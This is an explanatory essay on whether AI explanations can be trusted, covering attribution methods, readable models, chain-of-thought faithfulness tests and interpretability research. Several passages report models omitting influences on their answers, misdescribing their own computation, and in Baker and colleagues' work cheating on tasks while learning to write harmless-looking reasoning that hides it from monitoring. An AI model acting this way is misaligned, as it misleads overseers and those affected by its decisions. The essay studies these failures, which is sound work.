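These are tiny invented models, so real ones might behave better. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) examined the question for SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Both methods are "complete", meaning that the attributions add up to the gap between the output and the baseline. They are also "linear", meaning that if a model adds up a separate effect for each input, each input's attribution depends only on that input's effect.

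The researchers proved that these properties don't guarantee that a user can tell how the model would respond to a change. For model types as flexible as ordinary neural networks, there are always two models that give an input the same attribution in a particular case, even though raising that input raises one model's output and lowers the other's. Someone who sees only the attribution, and knows nothing more about the model, has no guarantee of predicting the direction better than by guessing at random. This is because the attribution also reflects how the model treats baseline cases, which may be very unlike the case being explained.

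A theorem about the worst case might not matter much in practice, so the researchers also ran tests. They trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They used attributions to predict whether raising an input would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than random guessing in almost every test. LIME and gradients did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on images.

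To find the right answers, the researchers ran each network on 20 altered copies of a case for every input they tested. A bank could do the same for an applicant who wants to know whether a higher income would help. Trying higher incomes in the model takes little computation and answers the question directly. Harder questions take more runs. The researchers calculated that reliably checking whether a model responds to a ten-pixel watermark could take about 20,000.

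Other work criticises Shapley values on logical grounds. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) gives examples in which an input irrelevant to a prediction gets a higher value than a relevant one. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, proved that such examples exist for any number of inputs, though the proof doesn't show how often they occur in working systems.

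### Methods that disagree

If attributions measured a single fact about the model, different methods would give similar answers for the same case. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, tested whether they do. They applied LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient-based methods to models trained on four datasets, which covered criminal defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs. For each pair of methods, they measured how much their most important inputs overlapped, and whether those inputs had the same order and sign.

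Agreement between explanation methods varied widely. On news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position. On data about defendants, which had only seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP shared about 95% of their top patches, but the pixel rankings from Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad were almost uncorrelated (0.001).

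The team also interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom said they often ran into such disagreements. One had seen an explanation in which bankruptcy counted towards refusing a loan and another in which it counted against refusal. In 86% of responses to a separate survey, people either settled disagreements with an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or didn't know how to settle them. A loan reviewer is unlikely to have to choose between methods, because the bank's software will probably show only one method's answer.

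*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) offers a less alarming reading of these results. Many of the methods calculate different quantities, so we shouldn't expect them to agree. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change to this applicant's file, while SHAP compares the applicant with a set of other people. The paper argues that disagreement is evidence about a method's quality only when the methods use the same baseline and handle missing inputs the same way. Some of the disagreement is therefore not the fault of the methods, but knowing this doesn't help a reviewer whose screen shows a bar labelled "debt" and no baseline.

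How the bank stores its data can also change the explanation. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), researchers sorted one numerical input into bands, as a bank might do with income, and left the model unchanged. The predicted class changed in at most 5.8% of cases. Yet in 45–94% of cases, depending on the condition, the SHAP values changed substantially while the class stayed the same. LIME's values changed less, but were 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent when the researchers repeated the calculation. The ranking of the inputs hardly changed with either method, so a reviewer can more safely say that debt ranked first than that it added 3.5 points.

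### Explanations that ignore the model

A more basic test is whether an explanation depends on the model at all. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the learned parameters of trained image networks with random numbers, one layer at a time, until none remained. If a heatmap shows what the network has learned, this should change it beyond recognition.

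Maps from plain gradients changed when the researchers randomised the network, but maps from guided backpropagation stayed nearly the same however much of it they randomised. With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible even after they had randomised many layers, although the pattern of positive and negative values had broken down. The researchers also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, so that there was nothing real to learn, and guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the strokes in a handwritten digit. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without a trained model. Someone checking such a map by eye would see the outline of a bird and could easily conclude that the network had recognised it.

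*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the test's outcome depends on the images. In a picture with a single object, any reasonable map will highlight that object, whatever the network has learned. When researchers put two objects in each picture and trained the network to label only one, guided backpropagation highlighted the right one and passed the test. The original result therefore shows that a sensible-looking map is weak evidence of what the network has learned, but it doesn't prove that the method is useless.

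A developer can also deliberately make the explanation software produce misleading results. LIME and KernelSHAP query the model with artificial files, which often look different from real ones. A developer could build a model that discriminates against real applicants but gives harmless answers whenever a file looks artificial, so the explanation would describe only the harmless behaviour. Krishna and colleagues cite work by Slack and others showing that both methods can be manipulated to make a biased model look fair. A reviewer could not detect this by comparing the explanation with the applicant's documents.

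Even a faithful explanation may not be enough for a reviewer to understand a model's decisions. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* that fully correct attributions helped only some readers predict a simulated AI's decisions.

### Models simple enough to read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks that organisations should stop trying to explain black boxes in high-stakes decisions and instead use models that people can read directly. She argues that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the model perfectly could replace it. An explanation that matches the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the user can't tell which cases those are. Even an explanation that predicts every output may use different inputs from the model, just as the income and postcode models could agree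 on almost every loan.

Rudin's best-known example concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. An algorithm called CORELS produced a model for the same task that consists of three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person is:

- a man aged 18 to 20,
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, or
- anyone with more than three previous offences.

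For everyone else it predicts no arrest. Its error rates on data from Broward County, Florida, were similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Short models are also easier to apply correctly. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, the chance of at least one error in 130 entries is about 73%.

CORELS chooses its rules by minimising the share of training cases it gets wrong plus a penalty, λ, for each rule. With λ at 0.01, it keeps a rule only if the rule cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. Checking every possible list would take far too long, but mathematical shortcuts let the algorithm find the best one for the Florida data in under a minute. Other readable models use points. One that Rudin describes adds a point if a prisoner is 18 to 24 on release, subtracts one if they are 40 or older, and converts the total into a risk. A score of 1 means a 50% risk.

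A model like this would solve the problem of the two equal bars in the loan applicant's case. The reviewer could read the rule, see whether it contained "and" or "or", and tell the applicant exactly what would need to change.

Whether using a readable model reduces accuracy depends mostly on the data. Rudin's claim is strongest for tables of meaningful inputs, such as age, income and previous offences. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms Rudin's team compared differed by at most 1%, and being able to read the results helped the team find errors in the data and build better models. Beating COMPAS doesn't show that three rules can match a complex machine-learned model, because experts designed COMPAS by hand and Rudin thinks people could read it if the company published it. But Rudin cites other studies of reoffending in which readable models were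 about as accurate as standard machine-learning ones.

For images, Rudin accepts that deep learning is far more accurate than older methods, and suggests building some readability into the networks. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) describes one attempt, an image classifier designed to produce maps showing what each patch of a picture contributes. The maps changed greatly when the researchers randomised the classifier's parameters, as maps that reflect the model should. But such a map shows where the evidence is, not how the network interprets it, so it is much less readable than a list of three rules.

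Other researchers expect a trade-off more often. Lundberg and Lee developed SHAP because they thought complex models were often the most accurate on large datasets. A bank can test for a trade-off by training both kinds of model on its own records and comparing them. Rudin suggests requiring organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate a readable model would be. A stronger version of this proposal would ban a black box whenever a readable model performs equally well, and *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) predicts that this would keep black boxes out of most high-stakes decisions. But even a small gap in accuracy can matter, since one percentage point across 100,000 loan applications is 1,000 decisions. Readable models also take more time and expertise to build, and Rudin admits that many organisations have no one who can build them.

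A loan reviewer can't always follow a readable model. Readers have to apply a rule list in the right order, and an algorithm that isn't designed to keep the list short may produce 200 conditions where five would do. Seeing the inputs can also falsely reassure reviewers. Wachter and colleagues cite a study in which models that mainly used inputs people considered fair were less accurate and slightly more racially biased. Krishna and colleagues report that in experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others, people given a supposedly interpretable model could be worse at noticing and correcting its mistakes.

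## Reasons that language models give for their answers

Nobody can read a language model in full, as they can Rudin's three-rule model, but a language model can write out reasons in ordinary sentences. Suppose the bank gives the woman's loan application to a language model. The model writes that her repayments take up 40% of her salary, that she has changed jobs twice in a year and that her income therefore looks unstable, and it ends with "refuse". The reviewer now has a paragraph instead of a score, and it seems to state exactly why the model refused her.

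### How a model writes its reasoning

A language model produces text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. For every new token, it runs a calculation on all the text so far, including its own output, and picks one of the likelier continuations. It produces a chain of thought, the reasoning text before its answer, in the same way. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) describes the process in two stages. Given a question x, the model M first draws a chain of thought c from the distribution M(· | x), then draws an answer y from M(· | x, c).

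In the second expression, the model calculates its answer from both the question x and the reasoning c, so the reasoning can change the answer. But the answer can also depend on the question alone, and much of the research on chains of thought tries to work out whether the reasoning affected the answer.

Writing out the steps helps a model solve some problems. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model asked for the perimeter of a right-angled triangle with short sides of 5 cm and 12 cm. The model works out that the third side is 13 cm, then adds the three sides to get 30 cm. Once "13" is in the text, the model can use it when computing every later token.

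When a reviewer asks a model to explain an answer it has already given, the model writes new text with that answer as part of its input. The new text can't have influenced the answer. Barez and colleagues cite a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, added 36 and 59. When asked how, it described adding the digits column by column and carrying the one. Researchers who examined the network found that it had relied partly on something like a lookup table for sums of nearby numbers.

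Users of commercial products often see a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the original text. Anthropic's *Thinking*, the company's documentation for models up to Claude Fable 5.2, explains that a different model writes the summary. On newer models, even the summary is omitted unless a developer requests it, and no setting returns the original text. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide written for GPT-5.5, describes a similar arrangement, in which the hidden reasoning can run to tens of thousands of tokens. The guide includes a sample summary for a question about the capital of France, which calls the answer a well-known fact and mentions possibly adding something about the charm of Paris. The summary resembles a train of thought but doesn't explain how the network arrived at "Paris".

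Chains of thought read like explanations because they are written in the first person, go in order, and connect their steps with words like "so" and "because". Models learn to write from human text, where passages like this usually report somebody's reasons. The reviewer can also check many of the steps against the applicant's payslips, and can easily move from thinking a step is true to thinking it is why the model refused her.

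Some researchers also treat a chain of thought as a true account of the model's reasoning. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify the assumptions in 1,000 papers on chains of thought from April 2024 to June 2025. In 21.7% of the papers, the method or the safety argument depended on the account being true. Among papers on medical AI, the figure was 14 out of 35.

### The hint test

Nobody has a separate record of the model's reasoning to compare the text with. Researchers get around this by planting a cause themselves and seeing whether the text mentions it. The usual test has four steps:

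1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say A.
2. Add a hint that points to a different answer, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C", and ask again.
3. Keep the case only if the answer changes to C.
4. Read the new chain of thought and see whether it mentions the hint.

If the answer changed and the text doesn't mention the professor, the text omits something that affected the answer. Answers can also change by chance. Zaman and Srivastava avoided this in their main test by having the model always choose the most likely token.

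The bank could run the test on the loan application by submitting it twice, once unchanged and once with a clerk's note that the branch manager expects a refusal. If the answer changed from "approve" to "refuse" and the explanation mentioned unstable income but not the manager, the reviewer would be reading an explanation that left out the reason the answer changed.

Turpin and colleagues introduced the test in 2023. According to Barez and colleagues, Turpin's team arranged the options in a prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position even when it was wrong, and they produced detailed reasons for the wrong answers without ever mentioning the order of the options. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%.

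In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested newer models trained to reason at length by putting an answer in the prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the planted answer about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

Other experiments found quite different rates. Barez and colleagues report that Chua and Evans found 59% for DeepSeek-R1 and 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which suggests that training a model to reason makes it mention hints more often. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) examined hard science questions on which a hint had changed the model's answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. The experiments used different hints and different rules for what counts as a mention, so a single rate is weak evidence of how often a model mentions hints in general.

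### Asking the model about the hint

Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, ran 9,154 trials in December 2025 on 11 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, using hints that all pointed to wrong answers. Models given ordinary instructions to think step by step mentioned the hint in 20.7% of 1,908 trials. The rate was 2.0% for GPT-5.2 and 48.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Mehta then asked each model whether it had noticed any hints and whether they had influenced its reasoning, and 99.4% of the replies confirmed noticing one. Telling the models that someone was monitoring their reasoning barely changed how often they mentioned hints (21.8%).

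The evidence doesn't establish Mehta's conclusion that the models noticed the hints and deliberately left them out. The hint was still in the conversation when the follow-up question was asked, so a model could have picked it out then even if it hadn't noticed it the first time. The question was also leading, as Mehta acknowledges.

The 20.7% figure also has problems. It includes trials in which the hint had no visible effect. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly answered that GDP stands for "gross domestic product" and didn't mention a tag that marked another option as verified, but this omission hid nothing about why the model gave its answer. Mehta also counted mentions by searching for words such as "notice" and "verified", and didn't run the same questions without hints, so the models might have given some of the hinted wrong answers anyway. OpenAI doesn't release raw reasoning, so the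 2.0% figure for GPT-5.2 is based on the text that users see, which may differ from the reasoning behind it.

Mehta's figures also conflict. The paper lists 317 cases in which a model chose the hinted answer without mentioning the hint and then denied it in the follow-up. But if about 99% of follow-up replies confirmed noticing a hint, only about 33 could be denials. The follow-up question covered both noticing and influence, so in many of the 317 cases the model may have admitted noticing the hint but denied that it influenced the answer.

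In the condition most useful to reviewers, Mehta told the models to check for hints before answering and report any they found. Every response in the main experiment then mentioned the hint, as did 85–90% in a later one. But when the models got the same instruction with questions that contained no hint, 68.2% of 220 responses still reported one. The instruction also seemed to make answers worse. In another experiment, accuracy was 27.7% with the instruction and 43.6% without it, and models given the instruction chose the hinted wrong answer more often. A reviewer who tells a model to declare outside influences will therefore get many false reports along with the true ones.

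Reviewers can also supply the hint themselves. Mehta compared seven kinds of hint, and models gave the hinted answer most often (in 45.5% of trials) when the prompt said that a user who is usually correct believed it. An employee who writes "this looks like a refusal to me, what do you think?" gives the model this kind of hint and may get back a well-argued refusal. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that each such answer can look coherent when read alone. The user's influence shows only when someone compares the answers to several versions of the same question, and a reviewer with one file has only one version.

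### Unfaithful or just incomplete

Zaman and Srivastava accept that chains of thought leave out hints, but they call such chains incomplete and reserve "unfaithful" for those that misdescribe the reasoning. They argue that a model's calculation is spread across many parts of the network at once, so any readable account has to leave most of it out. A chain that omits the hint may still include other factors that affected the answer.

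Researchers repeated the hint test on three small models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and at least 80% of the chains of thought failed in every setting. They then replaced each failed chain with three dots, which should not have changed the answer if the chain had no effect on it. The answer changed more than 20% of the time in many settings and about 60% of the time in one, so some of these chains had affected the answer without mentioning the hint.

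A hint can also affect the answer through the model's chain of thought. In the loan case, the clerk's note might lead the model to write "her income looks unstable", which might then lead it to refuse the loan. Both the note and the phrase would be real causes of the refusal. Zaman and Srivastava found effects of this kind with a statistical method that separates a hint's direct influence on the answer from its influence through the chain of thought.

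Zaman and Srivastava's other argument is based on repeated attempts. They generated 128 chains of thought per question and calculated the chance that at least one out of k would mention the hint. With the professor hint, Gemma 3 4B reached almost 90% at k = 16, while the other two models stayed below 50%. When the hint was a formatting tag or a pattern of black squares, extra attempts hardly raised the chance. They take the rise for the professor hint as a sign that the accounts that left out the hint were merely incomplete.

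This is less reassuring than it sounds, because a reviewer reads only one chain. If a model mentions a hint in one chain out of eight, the chance that at least one of 16 chains mentions it is about 88%, since 1 − (7/8)^16 ≈ 0.88, but the chance that the reviewer's chain does is only one in eight. Zaman and Srivastava are right that leaving out the hint doesn't make the rest of the text false. But if the applicant wants to know why the bank refused her, the manager's opinion may be what she most needs to hear.

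### Which steps made a difference

Hint tests give one verdict on a whole chain. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured individual steps. They define the importance of a step as its "advantage", a quantity from reinforcement learning:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here, s is the prompt plus all the reasoning so far, and a is the next step. V(s) is the chance that the model, continuing from s, ends with the same answer it originally gave. Q(s, a) is that chance once step a is added to the text. An advantage of zero means the step did not change the model's chance of reaching that answer.

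The researchers estimated these chances by cutting the chain off at each step and having the model finish it 50 times. If 26 of 50 reruns starting just before a step reach the original answer, and 47 of 50 starting just after it do, V is 0.52, Q is 0.94 and the advantage is 0.42.

Those are roughly the numbers for a step in one of their examples, a competition geometry problem. The step, "Alternatively, maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A", uncovered a wrong sign. Eighty-five steps earlier, the model had expressed doubt in much the same way. It wrote "maybe I made an error in the problem setup" and went back to check, but that step changed nothing.

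Fifty reruns give only a rough estimate, with a typical error of about 7 percentage points when the true chance is near one half. Du and colleagues therefore looked for lasting jumps along the whole chain instead of comparing each step only with the one before. They called a step consequential if it was at least 95% likely to have moved the chance by more than 10 points. In the main test set, such steps made up only 1.8% of those written by Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba, with its longer "thinking" mode turned off.

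The team then tested whether other language models, rather than people, could find the consequential steps from the text alone. Without special training, the best model did better than chance but reached only about a ninth of the highest score that the noisy measurements allowed. Training on examples helped a lot when the solution was wrong. Of the 0.5% of steps that trained models rated most important in wrong solutions, 55–60% were consequential, which was close to the best possible result. In correct solutions, only 8–16% were, although about 72% was possible.

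The result for wrong solutions may be good simply because the consequential step was often the one that stated the final answer. Correct solutions are harder and matter more to most reviewers, who want to know what led the model to its answer.

Trained models mostly failed to pick out the decisive step in the reasoning from dozens or hundreds that sound alike. Human readers might do better, but they would face the same task. The reasoning came from Qwen3 models working on maths problems. These models have 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, which makes them much smaller than the models that companies now sell.

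A step with a low advantage can still be useful. If a model works out a subtotal correctly every time, writing it down doesn't raise the model's chance of reaching the right answer, because that chance already included the step. Without the subtotal, though, the answer might be wrong. Du and colleagues give a similar example from logic. Their measure shows where the outcome was still uncertain, so it is most informative on problems that the model sometimes gets wrong.

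They also combined it with a hint test. They gave Qwen3-1.7B 100 stories in which most readers thought the author had behaved badly, and added a hint that the author was not in the wrong. The model judged the author not in the wrong 95% of the time with the hint and 37% of the time without it. The share of responses with at least one consequential step was 58% without the hint and 15% with it. In most of the hinted cases, then, no step made a measurable difference, so a chain can pass the hint test by mentioning the hint even when neither that mention nor any other step had a measurable effect.

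### Whether reasoning text explains an answer

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought isn't an explanation unless someone has tested it. To count as faithful, in their view, it has to meet four conditions:

- Each step makes a difference to the conclusion.
- The conclusion depends on the steps, and not on something else that the steps cover up.
- The text includes every critical cause.
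- The steps follow the standards of good reasoning, such as logic or the relevant law.

The fourth condition is odd, since a model could reason badly and still report its reasoning accurately. Barez and colleagues concede that this condition isn't strict. They also don't ask for every internal calculation, and they accept a simplified account if it contains the causes that matter and connects them correctly.

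Chains of thought can fail these conditions less dramatically than by hiding a hint. In one example, a model writes that the long side of a triangle is 16 when it should be 13, then uses 13 in the next step without comment and gets the right perimeter. Following the written steps would have given a different answer, so the model must have done some of the work outside the text. A careful reviewer could catch this mismatch, but a memorised shortcut is harder to spot because the text around it can be fully coherent.

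Other researchers, including Emmons and colleagues (2025), think a model's written reasoning is informative when the task is too hard for the model to solve without it. As Barez and colleagues summarise this view, the reasoning is then part of the computation, because the model has to write down intermediate results to use them. They cite Baker and colleagues, who could see from a model's chains of thought that it was cheating on its tasks. But when Baker and colleagues rewarded the model for reasoning that looked harmless, it learned to write such reasoning and kept cheating.

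Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested how much a question's difficulty affects whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps, put an error into one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue from there. The text was "load-bearing" if the model followed the error to a wrong answer, but if the model still reached the right answer, that step didn't determine the result. The three sets of questions were school maths problems, exam questions in many subjects, and a collection of harder reasoning puzzles.

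| Model | School maths | Exam questions | Hard puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

*Share of cases in which the model followed the inserted error to a wrong answer*

Gemma's and Llama's answers depended on the written steps more often on the harder sets. The sets also differed in the kinds of error that the researchers inserted, so comparisons with the same kind of error are better evidence. When the researchers changed a number, Gemma's answer followed the change 3.9% of the time in school maths problems and 64.5% of the time in difficult multi-step arithmetic. Among the exam subjects, the share ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for global facts.

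The numbers for the hardest set are probably too high. Two people checked a random sample of Gemma's cases and found that it had followed the error in 24% of the hard puzzles, compared with 44% according to the automatic labels. That was still more than the 15% they found for exam questions and the 0% for school maths.

DeepSeek's model, which had special training in reasoning, followed errors much less often and didn't show the same steady rise. All three models are small by current standards, so the pattern may not hold for the models that a bank would buy. Llama's higher numbers on the same questions suggest that difficulty also depends on the model. A loan file that takes an employee half an hour may be easy for a large current model, so the model's written reasoning could have less influence on its answer.

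Text that affects a model's answer can still leave out a cause of that answer. Jia and Mu say that they measured whether the text affects the answer, not whether the text reflects the computation that produced it. For example, the phrase "Her income looks unstable" could lead the model to refuse, even though the model wrote the phrase because of the woman's postcode.

The two sides therefore often measure different things. Jia, Benton and Easley separate three properties of a faithful chain. A chain is sufficient if its text contains enough to determine the answer, complete if the prompt adds no information about the answer once the text is known, and necessary if changing the text would change the answer. Hint tests mostly check completeness, while inserting errors checks necessity. A chain can pass either test and fail the other, so Barez and colleagues and Emmons and colleagues can both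 be right about the same model.

### Reading a single chain

Barez and colleagues' view implies that the loan reviewer should treat the paragraph about the woman's income as a list of claims to check against the documents. If the claims are correct, they may justify the refusal. The paragraph isn't evidence that the model ignored her postcode or the clerk's note, since models often leave out things that changed their answers. Barez and colleagues still want people to use chains of thought for communication and monitoring, but they want anyone who claims that the text explains the model to publish tests of its faithfulness as well.

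If Emmons and colleagues are right, a reviewer can learn more from a model's written reasoning when the task can't be done without it, such as reconciling a year of irregular payments from six clients. If the reviewer finds a mistake in the fourth month, the final figure probably depends on it. If the model had to plan something improper in order to carry it out, the plan may well appear in the text. Reading the reasoning works better for finding problems than for ruling them out, because reasoning that looks sound might not reflect how the model reached its answer.

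The reviewer can't tell from the text which it is. Jia and colleagues point out that necessity can't be judged from a transcript, because someone has to change the text and see what happens to the answer. Completeness is also hard to judge from one transcript, because an omitted cause doesn't appear in it. A bank could test for some causes by deleting the clerk's note or changing the postcode and running the file several times, as the engineers did with the scoring model. The explanation would then come from comparing the runs, and the bank would use the model's stated reasons only to decide what to change.

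Some people think it is too strict to require that a model's stated reasons match what produced its answer, because people also give tidy reasons for decisions they made on other grounds. A loan officer who says "unstable income" may have disliked the applicant's manner. Barez and colleagues reply that people in important jobs face cross-examination and have to produce documents, while readers often accept a model's reasoning without any such check. They add that training can teach a model to write reasoning that is separate from what drives its answers, and that engineers may inspect a model's workings in ways that nobody may inspect a person's mind. A doctor might still reasonably value a textbook account of a diagnosis that the model had copied from a similar case. The account would not explain what caused the model's answer, but it would be a good justification because it helps the doctor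 check whether the diagnosis is right.

The newest commercial models in these experiments are those Mehta tested in December 2025, and their makers have since released several newer versions. Anthropic doesn't release the raw reasoning of Claude Fable 5.2, so outside researchers can't repeat the tests on it. They can test the summaries, but if a summary doesn't mention a hint, they can't tell whether the reasoning left it out or the second model dropped it while summarising. The bank's reviewer, who reads the same kind of summary, can't tell either.

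## What researchers can read inside a model

Researchers at the company that built a model can record every number it computes while it reads the woman's loan application and writes "refuse", so they don't have to rely on its written reasoning. Their field, mechanistic interpretability, tries to explain a model's outputs by the calculations inside it. Nobody can give the bank's reviewer a fuller explanation of the model than these researchers can find.

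### Tracing a single answer

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model, arrived at particular answers. The numbers a model computes are easy to record but hard to interpret, because a single unit of the network, called a neuron, often seems to respond to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a substitute for the neurons, made of 30 million "features", only a few of which are active at any moment. They labelled features by reading passages of text that activate them. Some features respond to mentions of Texas, and others to the idea of a capital city.

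Next they worked out how the features active on one prompt influenced each other. Given the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude answers "Austin". Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to activate features that make the model write "Austin". The researchers call a full map of these influences an attribution graph. It is too complicated to read, so they removed minor connections and grouped similar features by hand.

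The graph describes the substitute, and Claude itself may work differently, so the last step is to change features inside Claude and check how its answers change. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, Claude named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, taken from a prompt about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento". If Claude had not used the Texas step, swapping it would probably not have changed the answer as they predicted.

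This method also produced the evidence that Claude didn't add 36 and 59 by carrying the one, as it said it had. The trace shows two calculations running in parallel. One estimates the total, combining "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get "near 92". The other works out only the last digit, using a memorised rule that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Together they give 95. Claude's explanation therefore justifies the answer but doesn't describe how the model reached it. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add and to describe addition in separate ways, and took its description from explanations in its training text.

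Tracing gave the researchers satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from that quarter, and even these capture only a small fraction of what the model did. This is partly because the substitute doesn't match the original network exactly, and the researchers fill the gap with "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. The researchers also don't explain the model's attention patterns, which control how information moves from one word to another. The Dallas prompt is nine words long, while a loan file may run to dozens of pages.

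### Translating activity into text

Newer tools turn a network's internal activity into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) start with an activation, the list of numbers the network holds at one point in the text. One language model, the verbalizer, writes a description of the list. Another, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to reproduce the numbers. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, measured by the "fraction of variance explained":

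FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h is the original activation, ĥ is the reconstruction, h̄ is the average activation and E means the average over many examples. A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 means it is perfect. The trained pairs scored 0.6 to 0.8.

The Anthropic team used the method on an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English questions in other languages. In one case it answered in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, and before the word "vodka", the only obvious cue in the user's message. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected faulty training data, and found examples in which the question had been translated into English but the answer was still in its original language.

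A loan reviewer would want to know about such an influence. The descriptions can also reveal traits that a model infers about a user, such as gender or occupation. If the description for the woman's file included "probably a recent immigrant", the reviewer would learn something that might not appear in the written reasons. This would show that the network held the information, but not that the refusal depended on it.

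To find out whether information inside a model affected its decision, someone would have to change the information and see whether the decision changes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this in an artificial test, asking Opus 4.6 for an odd number while a background instruction rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then edited a text description of the model's activations so that it referred to a penalty for even numbers, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's activity. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. However, the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it on the public version of the model.

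### Whether the translation is faithful

The description is also written by a language model, so it raises the same question as a chain of thought. Training rewards descriptions that help the reconstructor, whether or not they are true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions contain false statements at a substantial rate, which didn't fall during training. For example, given a passage about Korean history, the verbalizer named a historical source that the passage didn't mention.

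Descriptions are more reliable about the general theme of a passage than about its details, and statements that recur over several neighbouring words are more likely to be true. Deleting a true statement also tends to worsen the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference is too noisy to show whether a particular statement is true.

All of these checks used statements about the passage, which a reader can compare with the text. Nobody can check a statement like "the model suspects a test" that way. The verbalizer might also draw on its own knowledge to infer something that the activation doesn't contain. The researchers therefore use the descriptions to form hypotheses, which they test by other methods.

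Another approach uses a model's internal activity to judge whether its chain of thought is faithful. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) does this with the Jacobian lens, which estimates which words the activity at each layer makes the model more likely to write later. The team trained a classifier on chains already labelled faithful or unfaithful. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on the two kinds, was 0.749 for chains from Qwen3 and 0.737 for chains from Llama 3.1, compared with 0.5 for guessing. A language model that judged Qwen3's chains from the text alone averaged 0.575, so the internal activity contained useful evidence that the text did not.

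The classifier would still give reviewers unreliable warnings. Suppose 100 chains in every 1,000 are unfaithful and the classifier is right 74% of the time on both kinds. It will flag 74 unfaithful chains and 234 faithful ones, so fewer than one warning in four will be correct. The lens may improve. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that shows the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably, mainly by discarding noisy data.

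### How close researchers are to a full account

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand networks completely, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. In December 2026, Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that this had proved difficult and that the team now favours safety work likely to be useful within 6 to 18 months. There has been more progress in turning a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic uses monitors based on such tools in production, but the team doesn't yet consider them dependable enough to be the main safeguard. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, noting that most existing techniques struggle with large models, complex settings and long chains of thought.

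Lindsey also sees urgency because newer models can do more of their work without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. If this trend continues, people will learn less about a model from its written reasoning and depend more on tools for examining its internals.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Cammarata that the interpretability company Goodfire published in October 2026, is much more optimistic. It argues that researchers were wrong to think that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, so researchers may not need a substitute like the one in the Claude study. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open model, have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In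 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of the neurons it examined.

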